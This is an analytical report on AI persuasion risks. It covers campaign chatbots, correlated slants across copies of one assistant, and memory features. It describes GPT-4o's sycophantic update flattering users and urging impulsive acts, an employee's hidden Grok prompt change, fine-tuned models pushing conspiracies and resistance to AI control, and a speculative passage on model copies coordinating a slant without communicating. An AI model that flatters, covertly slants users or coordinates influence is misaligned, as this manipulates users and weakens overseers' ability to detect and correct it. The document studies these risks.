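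Comparing the 2025 and 2026 studies also suggests that persuasion and autonomy have not grown together. The more persuasive version of GPT-4o, from March 2025, already moved people's views by 11.8 points. The newer models in the 2026 study did only slightly better, although time horizons had grown several times over. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different issues and instructions. But if it is roughly right, a company watching for rising autonomy would have seen most of the rise after its models were already very persuasive.

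### Why the conversations work

Hackenburg and colleagues designed their 2025 experiments to find out what makes a model persuasive. The table shows how much each change added to the average shift.

| Change | Gain, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Picking the most promising of several replies (open models) | 2.3 |
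| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

A model's size affects its persuasiveness less than its later training does. The two versions of GPT-4o differed only in this later training, yet the gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the predicted gain from using a hundred times as much computing power. Size may help even less with static messages. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports diminishing returns in a test of 720 messages from 24 models.

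At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, predicted how much each reply would change the person's view, and the software sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. With this addition, Llama-3.1-8B is quite close to a real example of the small, cheap persuader that Anthropic's tiers would miss.

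The successful methods all make the model produce more factual claims. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence increased its checkable claims from fewer than ten per conversation to more than 25. Instructions based on psychological theories of persuasion, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, sometimes did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

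The 2026 study supports this explanation. Its AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly and made about 37 claims per conversation, while debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it made only about 12 claims and lost its whole advantage over the coached debaters. Shorter and slower messages differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that making fewer claims caused the loss. But across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were.

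The claims don't have to be true to persuade. When GPT-4o followed the instruction to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Lying doesn't seem to have made it persuasive, since telling another model to invent information produced no significant gain. It seems more likely that a model asked for a lot of evidence runs out of good evidence and keeps making claims. In the 2026 study, people who heard a higher share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. Checking each claim would not entirely remove the problem, because arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission, as David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 studies, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

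None of this requires planning beyond the conversation. The model needs subject knowledge and the ability to respond quickly to the last message with relevant claims. The software that picks replies looks ahead only to the end of the chat, which lasted at most ten turns in these experiments. Personal information helped only a little, which suggests that a persuader can do well in a first conversation without knowing much about the other person. As in Google DeepMind's manipulation studies, researchers supplied the goal and the audience, and the model needed no memory beyond the transcript of the current chat. A campaign could do the same by writing one instruction and using it to run a hundred thousand conversations.

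### From points to people

Whether these conversations matter in aggregate depends on five quantities:

lasting net shift = people reached × share who engage × average shift × share that persists × share not cancelled by opponents

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a campaign reaches 10 million people and 2% of them have a conversation with its chatbot. The average shift is 5 points, 40% of the shift persists, and no opponent cancels any of it. Then

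10,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 1 = 4,000

The campaign would have had 200,000 conversations and changed about 4,000 people's minds. It would have had to reach 2,500 people for each lasting change, mostly because 98% of them would never have talked to the chatbot.

The formula treats an average shift of 5 points as if five people in a hundred had changed sides. A 5-point average could also mean that a hundred people each became slightly warmer towards a policy and none would vote differently. Some experiments avoid this problem by counting supporters. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that a chatbot raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained after five weeks. A video of a teacher arguing for the same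 policy did equally well. In the 2026 study, 48% of people who began by opposing the AI's position ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the various human persuaders. Converting points to people is therefore not absurd, although it probably overstates how many people would change sides on a presidential candidate.

### Few people reply

It is much harder to get people's attention outside an experiment. Chen and colleagues advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two statements to the chatbot.

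Real campaigns have had almost the same reply rate. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, sent texts from an AI assistant to more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that over 10,000 replied, again about 0.9%. Javaid's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026) describes another company, Vector Political, that had sent 2.5 million texts by July and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one per hundred texts.

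The next table keeps the reach of 10 million but replaces the invented 2% with 0.9%, which gives 90,000 conversations. It takes the shifts and persistence from the experiments and still assumes no cancellation.

| Experiment | Average shift, in points | Share that persists | People still moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| American presidential candidates | 2.5 | A third after one month | 750 |
| British policy issues, GPT-4o | 9 | 39% after one month | 3,200 |
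| British policy issues, 2026 study | 12.9 | 14% after 5 to 10 months | 1,700 |
| Tuition for undocumented immigrants | 13 | 38% after five weeks | 4,500 |

For comparison, Joe Biden won Wisconsin in 2020 by about 20,700 votes. Each voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two, so about 10,350 switchers would have reversed the result. Every row in the table falls far short of that number, even though 10 million people is far more than the population of Wisconsin.

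However, an election campaign doesn't need its effects to last. If it holds the conversations in the last few days, nearly all of the shift may still be there when people vote, so the decay that seems to require repeated persuasion doesn't matter. If none of the effect had faded, the 10,000 or so conversations in Wisconsin would have switched about 250 votes, at 2.5 percentage points per conversation, and changed the margin by about 500. That would have been almost enough to reverse the 2000 presidential result in Florida, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes. It made no difference in Taylor's race, which she led by roughly 20 percentage points on election night, according to Burness (2026), in *Liberals Gain Seat on Wisconsin Supreme Court*.

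To reverse a margin of 20,700 votes with the same list of 1.1 million voters, a campaign would need to hold conversations with about 38% of them if each conversation moved people by 2.5 points. If each one moved people by 12.9 points, 7% would be enough. A presidential vote is more like the first case, and a vote on an obscure ballot measure may be more like the second.

### Would the effect survive outside a survey?

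Participants in most of these experiments were paid and had agreed to spend several minutes discussing politics. Those in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Outside an experiment, someone who gets a 300-word text about tuition fees has much less reason to read it.

It is hard to know how much to discount the results for this. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if the video ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, but answers ranged from 1% to 60%. If a chatbot's effect also fell to 14% of its size in the survey, the 4,500 people in the last row of the table would become 630.

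Whether chatbots are cheaper per vote than video advertisements also depends on how much of each one's survey effect remains in the real world. Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per vote and a video advertisement $100. But they assume that the video keeps only 1% of its survey effect while the chatbot keeps all of it, a limitation they acknowledge. If the video kept 14%, it would cost about $7 per vote, much less than the chatbot.

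There is some reason to treat chatbot conversations differently from advertisements, because someone who types replies must be paying attention, whereas a viewer can look away from an advertisement. Participants in the 2025 British study could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average. The 2026 follow-up also makes it less likely that people were just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, because few would keep up the pretence for ten months. These findings don't show that people who answer a campaign's text are as persuadable as paid volunteers. When Chen and colleagues compared transcripts, the paid survey participants seemed more willing to engage or easier to persuade than the people who came through Meta.

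Real campaign chatbots may also have to give up part of what makes AI persuasive. Javaid reports that Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin assistant, tells its bots to write a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. Such short messages suit a phone screen but leave little room for 37 factual claims. When the researchers limited the AI to short, slow messages, its persuasive effect fell by about four points, though it still did as well as a coached debater.

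Attention may become scarcer as more campaigns compete for it. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of midterm campaigns are trying chatbots that can hold thousands of conversations a day. One Ohio voter said she sometimes got five political texts in a day and found them very annoying. Jessica Alter, whose organisation helps Democrats with digital marketing, said political texting worked until campaigns overused it. A campaign that gets replies from 1% of people today might get half as many once every candidate has a chatbot.

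*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have focused too much on a message's effect per person and too little on how many people see it. The figures here support that view. In the formula, doubling the share of people who reply has the same effect as doubling the model's persuasiveness. The model already beats champion debaters, and the share who reply has much more room to grow.

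This also bears on the coupling claim, because the totals are small mainly for lack of an audience, and more autonomy would not by itself make people want to discuss politics with a stranger's chatbot. An agent might find cheaper ways to recruit them, but a good marketing department might too, and an assistant that people already consult every day wouldn't need to recruit anyone.

### Rival campaigns

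If both sides use equally good chatbots on equally many voters, their effects should roughly cancel. Suppose one campaign holds 100,000 conversations and its opponent holds 60,000. The opponent then offsets 60% of the first campaign's effect, which reduces the net effect in the illustrative example from 4,000 people to 1,600. In a well-funded national race, where both parties can buy the same models, the net effect might be very small.

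The effects cancel out only if both sides adopt the tools at about the same time. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republican campaigns have been quicker to use AI than Democratic ones. AI has also been used on the other side. The Wisconsin assistant supported a liberal judge, and CBS News describes a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, Ace Parsi, who dislikes AI but decided to use chatbots anyway. Parsi's decision is roughly what one would expect if competition pushes reluctant candidates to copy their opponents.

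The argument from rivals is weakest where there is no organised opposition. A local ballot measure may have a rich industry on one side and a few volunteers on the other. A foreign government that wants to damage a neighbour's reputation may find that nobody is paid to defend the neighbour, at least until someone notices the campaign. Many people also have weak opinions on these subjects, and the Massachusetts experiment suggests that short conversations have larger effects when opinions are weak. But a foreign government would still need people to talk to its chatbot, and the fake accounts described earlier mostly failed to attract any attention.

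Two opposing campaigns might leave an election result unchanged while both spread false claims to voters. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would shift opinions by an average of 15.9 points. The model would make about 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate. Across 90,000 conversations, that comes to roughly 590,000 inaccurate claims. An opponent using the same system at the same scale would add another 590,000.

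### Opinions and actions

Campaigns want votes, donations or signatures, but people often don't act on their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the researchers behind the British studies, found sizeable effects on both political behaviour and attitudes. However, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report that these effects can be uncorrelated, and that conversations full of information, which work best for changing opinions, are less effective at getting people to act.

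In their own test of behaviour, participants talked to an AI or to a professional canvasser, then decided how much of a real £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The researchers told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve, instead of giving it the instructions that worked best on opinions. Compared with people who had discussed something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked to the AI about 21 pence more. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no remaining effect from either.

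A £1 donation is an easy request, because the person has just received the money and can give it away with one click. Voting is harder for someone who would otherwise stay at home. Northeastern Global News' *Text messages get out the vote* (2026) describes a field experiment in which ordinary campaign texts had modest effects on turnout. Texts that only encouraged early voting led people to vote sooner but didn't increase turnout. Turnout rose only when the messages mentioned Election Day and applied some social pressure.

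People who are going to vote anyway should be more likely to act on a changed preference, since doing so takes no extra effort. So the formula is probably more reliable for switching these voters between two unfamiliar candidates than for turning non-voters into voters. The reports from Wisconsin and Vector Political count texts and conversations, not votes, so they don't show whether this is true. A campaign could learn more by sending the chatbot to a random half of its list and comparing the two halves. Public records would show who voted, but the campaign would need a survey to find out whom they voted for.

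### Which harms add up

Small shifts can add up to serious harm when the outcome depends on a total and one person can substitute for another. Elections and referendums are the clearest cases, because a campaign that needs 5,000 more votes can get them from any 5,000 voters. Fundraising for a fraudulent charity works similarly, and so would an effort to lower vaccination rates, where the harm grows with the number of people who refuse. None of these requires the AI to remember anyone or plan past the end of a chat, so the general reading of the coupling claim is wrong about how such harm can arise. The claim is easier to defend by pointing to the size of the known effects. At current reply rates, a campaign that reached millions of people would probably decide only an extremely close race, and the chatbot campaigns in Wisconsin and elsewhere have not been shown to change a result.

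Some harms require a large change in particular people's views. A 5-point shift across 200,000 voters might elect someone, but the same shift in one defence minister's opinion wouldn't change the minister's decision unless it was already very close. Persuading a thousand other people doesn't help, since only the minister can make that decision. The same is true of persuading a particular engineer to hand over a password, or the head of an AI company to remove a safeguard.

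Small shifts in many people's opinions can still affect an official indirectly. If chatbots persuaded 10,000 constituents to sign a petition, a nervous politician might change course without ever talking to a chatbot. This works only for decisions on which the official listens to the public. Influencing secret decisions, or decisions by people who don't answer to voters, would still require persuading the decision-maker directly, probably over many conversations.

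## A single change to an assistant used by millions

The Wisconsin campaign had to text more than a million voters to get about 10,000 conversations. By spring 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and they started the conversations themselves, often because they wanted advice. Anyone who can change how the model answers can influence many people without having to find an audience.

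### Many copies with the same slant

An assistant's users all talk to copies of the same model, or of a few models. Copies of a model share their weights, the numbers it learned in training, and usually their system prompt. If the model leans towards one side of an issue, the copy answering a teacher in Ohio and the copy answering a nurse in Leeds will both lean that way, without needing to communicate or plan. Correlated influence is a push in the same direction across many separate conversations, caused by the model or instructions they share.

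Human advisers have biases too, but their biases differ and largely cancel out. Suppose a million people each ask an adviser about a new tax, and each adviser moves one person's view by 5 points on a 100-point scale, in a random direction. After cancelling, the pushes typically add up to about 5 × √1,000,000, or 5,000 points, which is trivial across a million people. If the advisers are all copies with the same slant, the total is 5 million points. In general, for N conversations that each push by s, with a correlation of ρ between any two of them,

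typical net push = s × √(N + N(N − 1)ρ)

Even if the correlation between copies is only 0.01, the typical total is still about 500,000 points, a hundred times what independent advisers would produce.

Newspapers and television channels also push large audiences one way. But anyone can buy a newspaper and complain about its slant, whereas an assistant's users see only their own conversations. A company can also change an assistant quickly. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that several parties can modify a system prompt at any time and that users can't see the changes.

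### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, excessively agreeable, a behaviour AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The model also endorsed harmful and delusional statements, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

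The cause lay in a later stage of OpenAI's training, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

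Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal gives an honest reply 10 and a flattering one 7, while users give the honest reply 4 and the flattering one 9. If user ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 8.8 to 7.4. If they count for 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 8 to 7. The flattering reply moves ahead once the weight on user ratings passes 37.5%, and an engineer who raised it past that point might only have been trying to listen to users.

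OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good before release, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to launch, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that had learned to win approval would probably do well on those. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, which was not the problem here.

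The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt, which reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A mixture of reward signals, including users' own ratings, set the direction of this influence, and no person chose it. OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people acted on what the model told them, so the harm is unknown. A sycophantic model agrees with a socialist about socialism and with a conservative about conservatism, so its effects on an election would largely cancel out, but the harm to individuals would remain because one person's bad decision doesn't offset another's. If a fault like this led one in a million weekly users to do something seriously harmful, that would be about 500 people.

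### The Grok incident of May 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It is built into the social network X, where users can tag it in a public post and get a public reply. On 14 May 2025, its replies to unrelated questions began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the country's white minority. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked Grok for a player's statistics. Grok supplied them and then discussed attacks on white farmers.

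xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised modification to Grok's prompt on X at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial politics was 'unauthorised'* (2025) attributes the change to an employee. The company had a review process for prompt changes, but the person got round it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The strange replies lasted for a few hours. xAI reversed the change and promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

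Here a person set the direction, and Grok needed no long-term plan to follow it. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on readers. *Asking Grok* (2026) draws on 169,137 pairs of prompts and Grok replies from March to May 2025, a period that includes the incident, but posts can't establish what readers believed afterwards. The effect was probably small, because someone who asks about baseball and gets a reply about farm attacks is more likely to suspect a malfunction than to change their mind.

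The change would have been harder to spot if the employee had told Grok to mention farm attacks only when someone asked about South African politics, because the replies would have looked like ordinary answers. The fault was also unusually visible because Grok replied in public, while most conversations with assistants are private.

Publishing an assistant's prompts helps outsiders see changes to its instructions. *Who Controls the Conversation?* examines several changes that xAI made to Grok's prompt within one week in July 2025. In one of them, xAI told Grok to rely on independent analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. But outsiders cannot tell from a published prompt whether a model acquired a slant in training.

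### A slant from training in 2026

The closest incident in 2026 was harmless, but it shows how a model can acquire a habit that its developers didn't choose. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes models that kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

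OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality. One reward signal, meant to encourage a playful style, tended to score replies higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses used the Nerdy personality, but they contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other responses. The other third came from responses to which the reward had never applied. The habit had spread within the model, and OpenAI thinks it grew further when later training reused text that models had written.

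OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. By then it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which also had the habit, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the habit in Codex, its coding tool.

| Incident | What set the direction | How long it lasted | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Reward signals, including users' ratings | Up to five days | Early use and complaints |
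| Grok on South Africa | An instruction from an employee | A few hours | Irrelevant public replies |
| Goblins | A reward meant for one personality | Several months | A word that anyone could count |

Mentions of goblins are easy to count, but a political slant may not show up in any particular word. If the same reward had slightly favoured optimistic answers about AI companies, employees might have taken much longer to notice, and some might have thought the answers were correct.

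### Do models persuade without being asked?

In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) studied whether training can make a model start persuading people without being asked. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and 600 claims that ranged from accepted facts to conspiracy theories and incitement to crime. A simulated user expressed doubt about a claim, the model replied without any instruction to persuade, and another model judged whether the reply tried to persuade the user that the claim was true.

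The researchers first tried steering, or adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs to bring out a trait such as malice or sycophancy. The traits appeared, but the model didn't consistently try to persuade more often. Fine-tuning, which changes the weights through further training, had much larger effects. The researchers trained one version on replies in the style of a villain and another on about a thousand persuasive arguments about harmless subjects, after removing the deceptive ones.

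| Kind of claim | Original model | After villain training | After harmless persuasion training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 70% | 59% |
| Undermining control, such as ignoring legal limits on AI | 25% | 59% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 82% | 4% |

The last column is the most worrying because a company might do something similar for ordinary commercial reasons. A shop could train a chatbot to recommend shoes without expecting it to argue for conspiracy theories. But these are only attempts at persuasion, and nobody measured whether they would change a person's mind. The study also tested just one small model and one set of persuasive arguments, so larger models might behave differently.

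Current assistants use persuasive techniques constantly, if the term is defined broadly. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated everyday requests for information and advice and found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies from five models, compared with 63.4% of comments that people had written on Reddit about the same topics. However, the paper counts logical arguments and encouragement as techniques, and useful advice usually includes at least one of them. The figure is therefore better evidence that models give people reasons than that they push everyone the same way. It matters for correlated influence because a model with a slant would already be supplying arguments in nearly every reply, so the slant would only have to affect which arguments it chose.

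### Writing and searching with a slanted assistant

Two experiments published together in March 2026 tested the effect of biasing that choice. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports on 2,582 people, some of whom wrote short essays with an assistant that suggested how to finish their sentences. The researchers biased the suggestions toward one side of questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw these suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who didn't.

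On a scale from 0 to 100, that would be a shift of about 12 points, roughly as large as the effect of a whole conversation with a model trying to persuade. The comparison is rough because the scales and issues differ, but the result is striking because the assistant never openly argued for anything. Even people who accepted none of its suggestions shifted their views. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and a disclaimer that the AI could make mistakes didn't protect people from the effect.

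One explanation, from *Reactive Writers* (2026), is that people who write with such a tool spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more judging and developing the ones it presents. Even someone who rejects a suggestion about the Eighth Amendment has spent a moment thinking about that amendment instead of whatever would otherwise have come to mind.

The finding builds on older work. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those with a slanted assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant.

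The evidence on searching is also older. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked 299 Americans to learn about obscure political topics from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had secretly made liberal, conservative or neutral. Most people used it like a search engine. 80.7% began by asking what the topic was, and about 6% sought its opinion. Their views still tended to move towards the model's bias, even when it conflicted with their own party's position. However, on topics that liberals usually support, the liberal model moved people no further than the neutral one. In a second task, dividing a city budget, Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points. People who recognised the bias were apparently no less affected.

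The neutral model had itself moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction on those topics. The model may have been slanted, or the facts about multifamily housing may make it sound appealing to people who know little about it. It is hard to tell which, and a company trying to keep its assistant neutral has the same problem.

### Would anyone notice?

All three incidents came to light, which somewhat supports the view that a company will notice and reverse a uniform bias. Millions of users are in a position to spot one, and the company can restore an old version within a day, a remedy that a propagandist's readers lack. But we know only about the slants that someone noticed. Noticing also seems to take longer when the slant is less obvious, since it took hours for Grok and months for the goblins.

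A weaker slant can have more total influence if it lasts longer. One that is a tenth as strong as GPT-4o's flattery but lasts 400 days instead of four would have ten times the total influence. Suppose that 1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users ask about a contested policy, and that a slant moves each of them by half a point. By the earlier formula for aggregate effects, this equals 25,000 people changing sides each week, if we ignore the effect fading and opponents pushing back.

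Detecting a half-point shift by surveying users would take about 78,000 people, split into two equal groups. This assumes that people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and that researchers want an 80% chance of finding the shift at the usual significance level. The largest British persuasion experiment was roughly that size. Measuring each person's view before and after would reduce the number, but the study would still be too large for a company to run easily before every update.

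Testing the model's answers is much easier because an auditor can ask a thousand versions of the same question and compare the replies. *Don't Change My View* (2025) proposes a way to audit models for ideological bias and uses Grok 4's original system prompt as the neutral baseline in one experiment. Comparisons like this can find changes between versions. They are less useful if the baseline was already slanted or the slant affects topics nobody thought to test.

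Some slants would also look like improvements. *Playing with the dials of belief* describes a hypothetical company that makes its assistant more soothing and hopeful in political conversations. If earlier training had treated anger about policing as abusive but anger about taxes as acceptable, the change might calm people who are angry about policing but not people who are angry about taxes. Nobody would have given the model a political instruction, and users might rate the new version more highly.

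Reversing a change restores the model but doesn't undo its effects on people's beliefs. The British experiments suggest that some of these effects last at least a month. Even after developers remove the cause of a behaviour, the next model may still show it, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.5. Sycophancy has been especially persistent. In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, Губайловский reports on a Stanford study in which almost half of the known weaknesses of language models had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them. Three weaknesses, including sycophancy, had got worse.

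### A bias without a plan

The GPT-4o and Grok incidents did not involve long-horizon autonomy. GPT-4o's goal came from a reward signal and Grok's from an employee. Each assistant acted on its goal across separate conversations without needing memory, because its weights or prompt stayed the same. Nobody had to plan a series of contacts. GPT-4o is also one of the models from the romance experiment that an autonomy threshold would not have flagged. Neither incident is known to have caused harm on a severe scale, so they are stronger evidence about how such harm could arise than about how likely it is.

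The same mechanism could serve different aims. A company could make its assistant favour the company's position on regulation. An intruder with a stolen login could do what the xAI employee did if the review process were weak. In both cases people choose the aim, as they do in fraud and covert propaganda. But a model could also acquire a leaning in training that nobody intended, which makes correlated influence relevant to misalignment in a way that scam scripts are not. A misaligned model has no staff, but it wouldn't need any to spread a slant. If training left a model inclined to tell people that limits on AI are unnecessary, every copy would do so from the day of release.

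A fair objection is that a bias lacks the advantages of a strategy. A biased model pushes a senator and a schoolboy doing homework in the same way, whereas a strategist can choose the right moment, concentrate on the people who matter and change course when something fails. A general increase in sympathy for AI companies might make regulation less likely, but that falls far short of a takeover.

However, a bias in a capable model may be closer to a strategy. Two friends who lose each other in a city can often meet again without phoning, because each works out where the other would go. Copies of one model are far more alike than two friends. Each could work out which answer would best serve a shared aim if every copy gave it, and they would probably reach the same conclusion without communicating. This requires strategic reasoning within a single conversation, but no long task. Training could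 also provide some adaptation, since a company that rewards replies users like will reinforce whichever slanted replies they like.

Copies acting this way still couldn't tell whether public opinion was changing, and they couldn't respond if a journalist exposed the pattern or the company prepared a replacement. An AI that could follow those events over months and adjust to them would have the long-horizon autonomy that the lone-AI reading requires.

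## Memory and companionship features that keep influence going

Copies of a slanted assistant can push a user the same way every day without knowing anything about that user. Many chatbots can now also remember their users, because developers have added memory. This matters for the coupling claim, under which memory of earlier contacts is one of the things only an autonomous AI could supply. If an ordinary product can continue a relationship from one conversation to the next, a chatbot that plans nothing could still stay in someone's life for months.

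### How a chatbot remembers

Talking to a language model doesn't change it. Its weights stay the same, and nothing from the conversation survives unless software saves it. Memory features usually work in four steps:

1. During or after a conversation, software picks out facts about the user or has a model write a summary.
2. The software stores this text outside the model.
3. When the user returns, it selects the stored text that seems relevant.
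4. It adds that text to the model's input, along with the user's new message.

The model is like a locum doctor who reads a patient's notes before an appointment and can ask how the knee is healing without having met the patient.

OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory has developed. The first version, from April 2024, mostly saved a fact when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking ChatGPT to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats without waiting for a request. The 2026 version also revises memories as time passes, so a trip planned for July later becomes a trip the user took. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can also draw on files and connected email, depending on the user's plan and region.

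Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use. Choosing "Don't mention this again" reduces later references to a fact without deleting its source. A remark someone made during a bad week in March could therefore affect an answer in September without appearing in the summary.

The details that the software saves about a user strongly affect later conversations. Someone who exchanges 3,000 words a day with a chatbot will exchange about 1.1 million in a year, and a 1,000-word summary is less than 0.1% of that length. A summary that mentions a divorce and sleepless nights will lead to different conversations from one that mentions cooking lessons, even if both are accurate.

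Stored context can also make a chatbot safer. On Monday a user might reveal an intention to hurt someone, then on Thursday ask an innocent-looking question, and a chatbot without memory would miss the connection. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short safety notes that carry such warnings from one chat to the next for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests of risks spread over several conversations, the notes and related training improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

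### Personas, notifications and habit

A persona is usually a passage in the system prompt that sets a chatbot's name, history and manner of speaking. Using the same passage each time keeps the character stable. Designers have long relied on stable characters. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) cites XiaoIce, a social chatbot that combined emotional understanding with a model of each user and had an architecture designed to sustain engagement.

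Notifications let the product contact the user first. If a user has mentioned a job interview on Friday, a timer and one short request to the model are enough to send "How did it go?" on Friday evening. The message may seem thoughtful, but sending it takes no more planning than a calendar reminder.

The user does most of the work by coming back. If someone who talks to a chatbot today has a probability r of doing so tomorrow, and that probability stays constant, the average unbroken run of days is

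1 / (1 − r)

Raising r, the chance that a user returns the next day, from 90% to 95% doubles the average run of daily use from 10 days to 20. A company might be able to raise r that much by changing when it sends notifications.

Trials suggest that people keep returning, at least for a few weeks. Participants in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week trial, used a wellbeing app on about 3.5 days a week, though the trial required only two. In the 14-day trial in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), people used a companion at a roughly steady rate. The accounts they wrote at the start of each session got about 3.4% shorter every day, or more than a third shorter over two weeks, yet they rated its help slightly more highly over time. They seem to have learned that they could write less and still get a useful reply.

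### A month of daily conversations

Lasting influence could show up as attachment to the chatbot, a change in wellbeing, new beliefs or different actions, and a user may experience one of these without the others.

In an early large trial, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more emotionally at the end of the trial, even after adjusting for their scores at the start.

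That result does not establish that talking to a chatbot longer makes people lonelier, because the participants chose how long to talk. A person whose month is going badly may both talk to a chatbot more and become lonelier. Loneliness fell slightly on average over the four weeks, but everyone in the study had a chatbot, so the time of year could explain the fall. The randomised parts of the study gave mixed results. Personal topics, which most resemble companionship, left people slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than a free choice of topic did.

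Participants were not heavy users either. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and received $100 for finishing, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

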